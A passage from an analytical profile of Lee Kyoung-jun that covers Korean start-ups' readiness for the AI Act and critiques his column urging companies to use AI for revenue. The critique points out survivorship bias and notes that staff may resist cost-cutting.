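Businesses have the opposite complaints about the Act. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they weren't ready to comply. The same rules apply to small and large firms. Helen Lee recommends a clearer definition of "high-impact", closer alignment with existing laws and a phased timetable with higher penalties.

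Lee Kyoung-jun does not appear to have commented publicly on the Act, on general AI (systems that could do most of what people can) or on catastrophic risk. At the roundtable he explained Google's caution by saying that regulation and legal risk slow large technology companies down, but this doesn't show what rules he would support.

### Revenue rather than cost-cutting

In a July 2026 *Electronic Times* column advising companies on AI, Lee writes that using it to cut costs inevitably increases anxiety, resistance and stagnation among staff, while using it to relieve problems in daily operations and create new demand gives people energy. He supports this with the AI systems he has helped build over 35 years, including the apartment planner for Hyundai. He says the successful ones consistently brought in sales by removing obstacles to revenue.

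He had already argued in 2023 that cheaper articles were no use to a media company that couldn't expand. In the column, he turns the same idea into a rule for managers and adds the effect on staff as another reason.

Lee's systems are better evidence than most columnists can offer, since several went into daily use and he knows them first-hand. But successes alone can't show what caused them. Suppose a developer has worked on 20 AI projects. Sixteen were meant to raise revenue, and four of those succeeded. The other four were meant to cut costs, and one succeeded. The success rate is 25% in both groups, so the aim made no difference. Yet four of the five successes were revenue projects, so a column about only the successes would make revenue projects seem to work better. To test the pattern, Lee would need to include the failures, and preferably projects that other people chose.

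It is also hard to say which systems count as revenue projects. The Hyundai planner mainly saved planning time, and its developers only hoped it would win more contracts. Lee's description could still be right, since a builder that plans faster may well win more work. But almost any saving can eventually lead to more sales, so if Lee decides afterwards which successes removed "friction" on the path to revenue, the pattern is nearly impossible to disprove.

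The claim about fear is more plausible, and it doesn't depend much on the 35 years of systems. People who expect to lose their jobs to a new tool have good reason not to help it work, and may keep what they know to themselves. That would have been a serious problem for Lee's early systems, which relied on planners explaining how they made decisions. Still, staff are likely to judge a project by what happens to their colleagues. If a company announces that AI is for growth and then stops replacing people who leave, staff will probably resist anyway. Lee's advice works best for a firm that can sell more, which may not be possible in a shrinking market.
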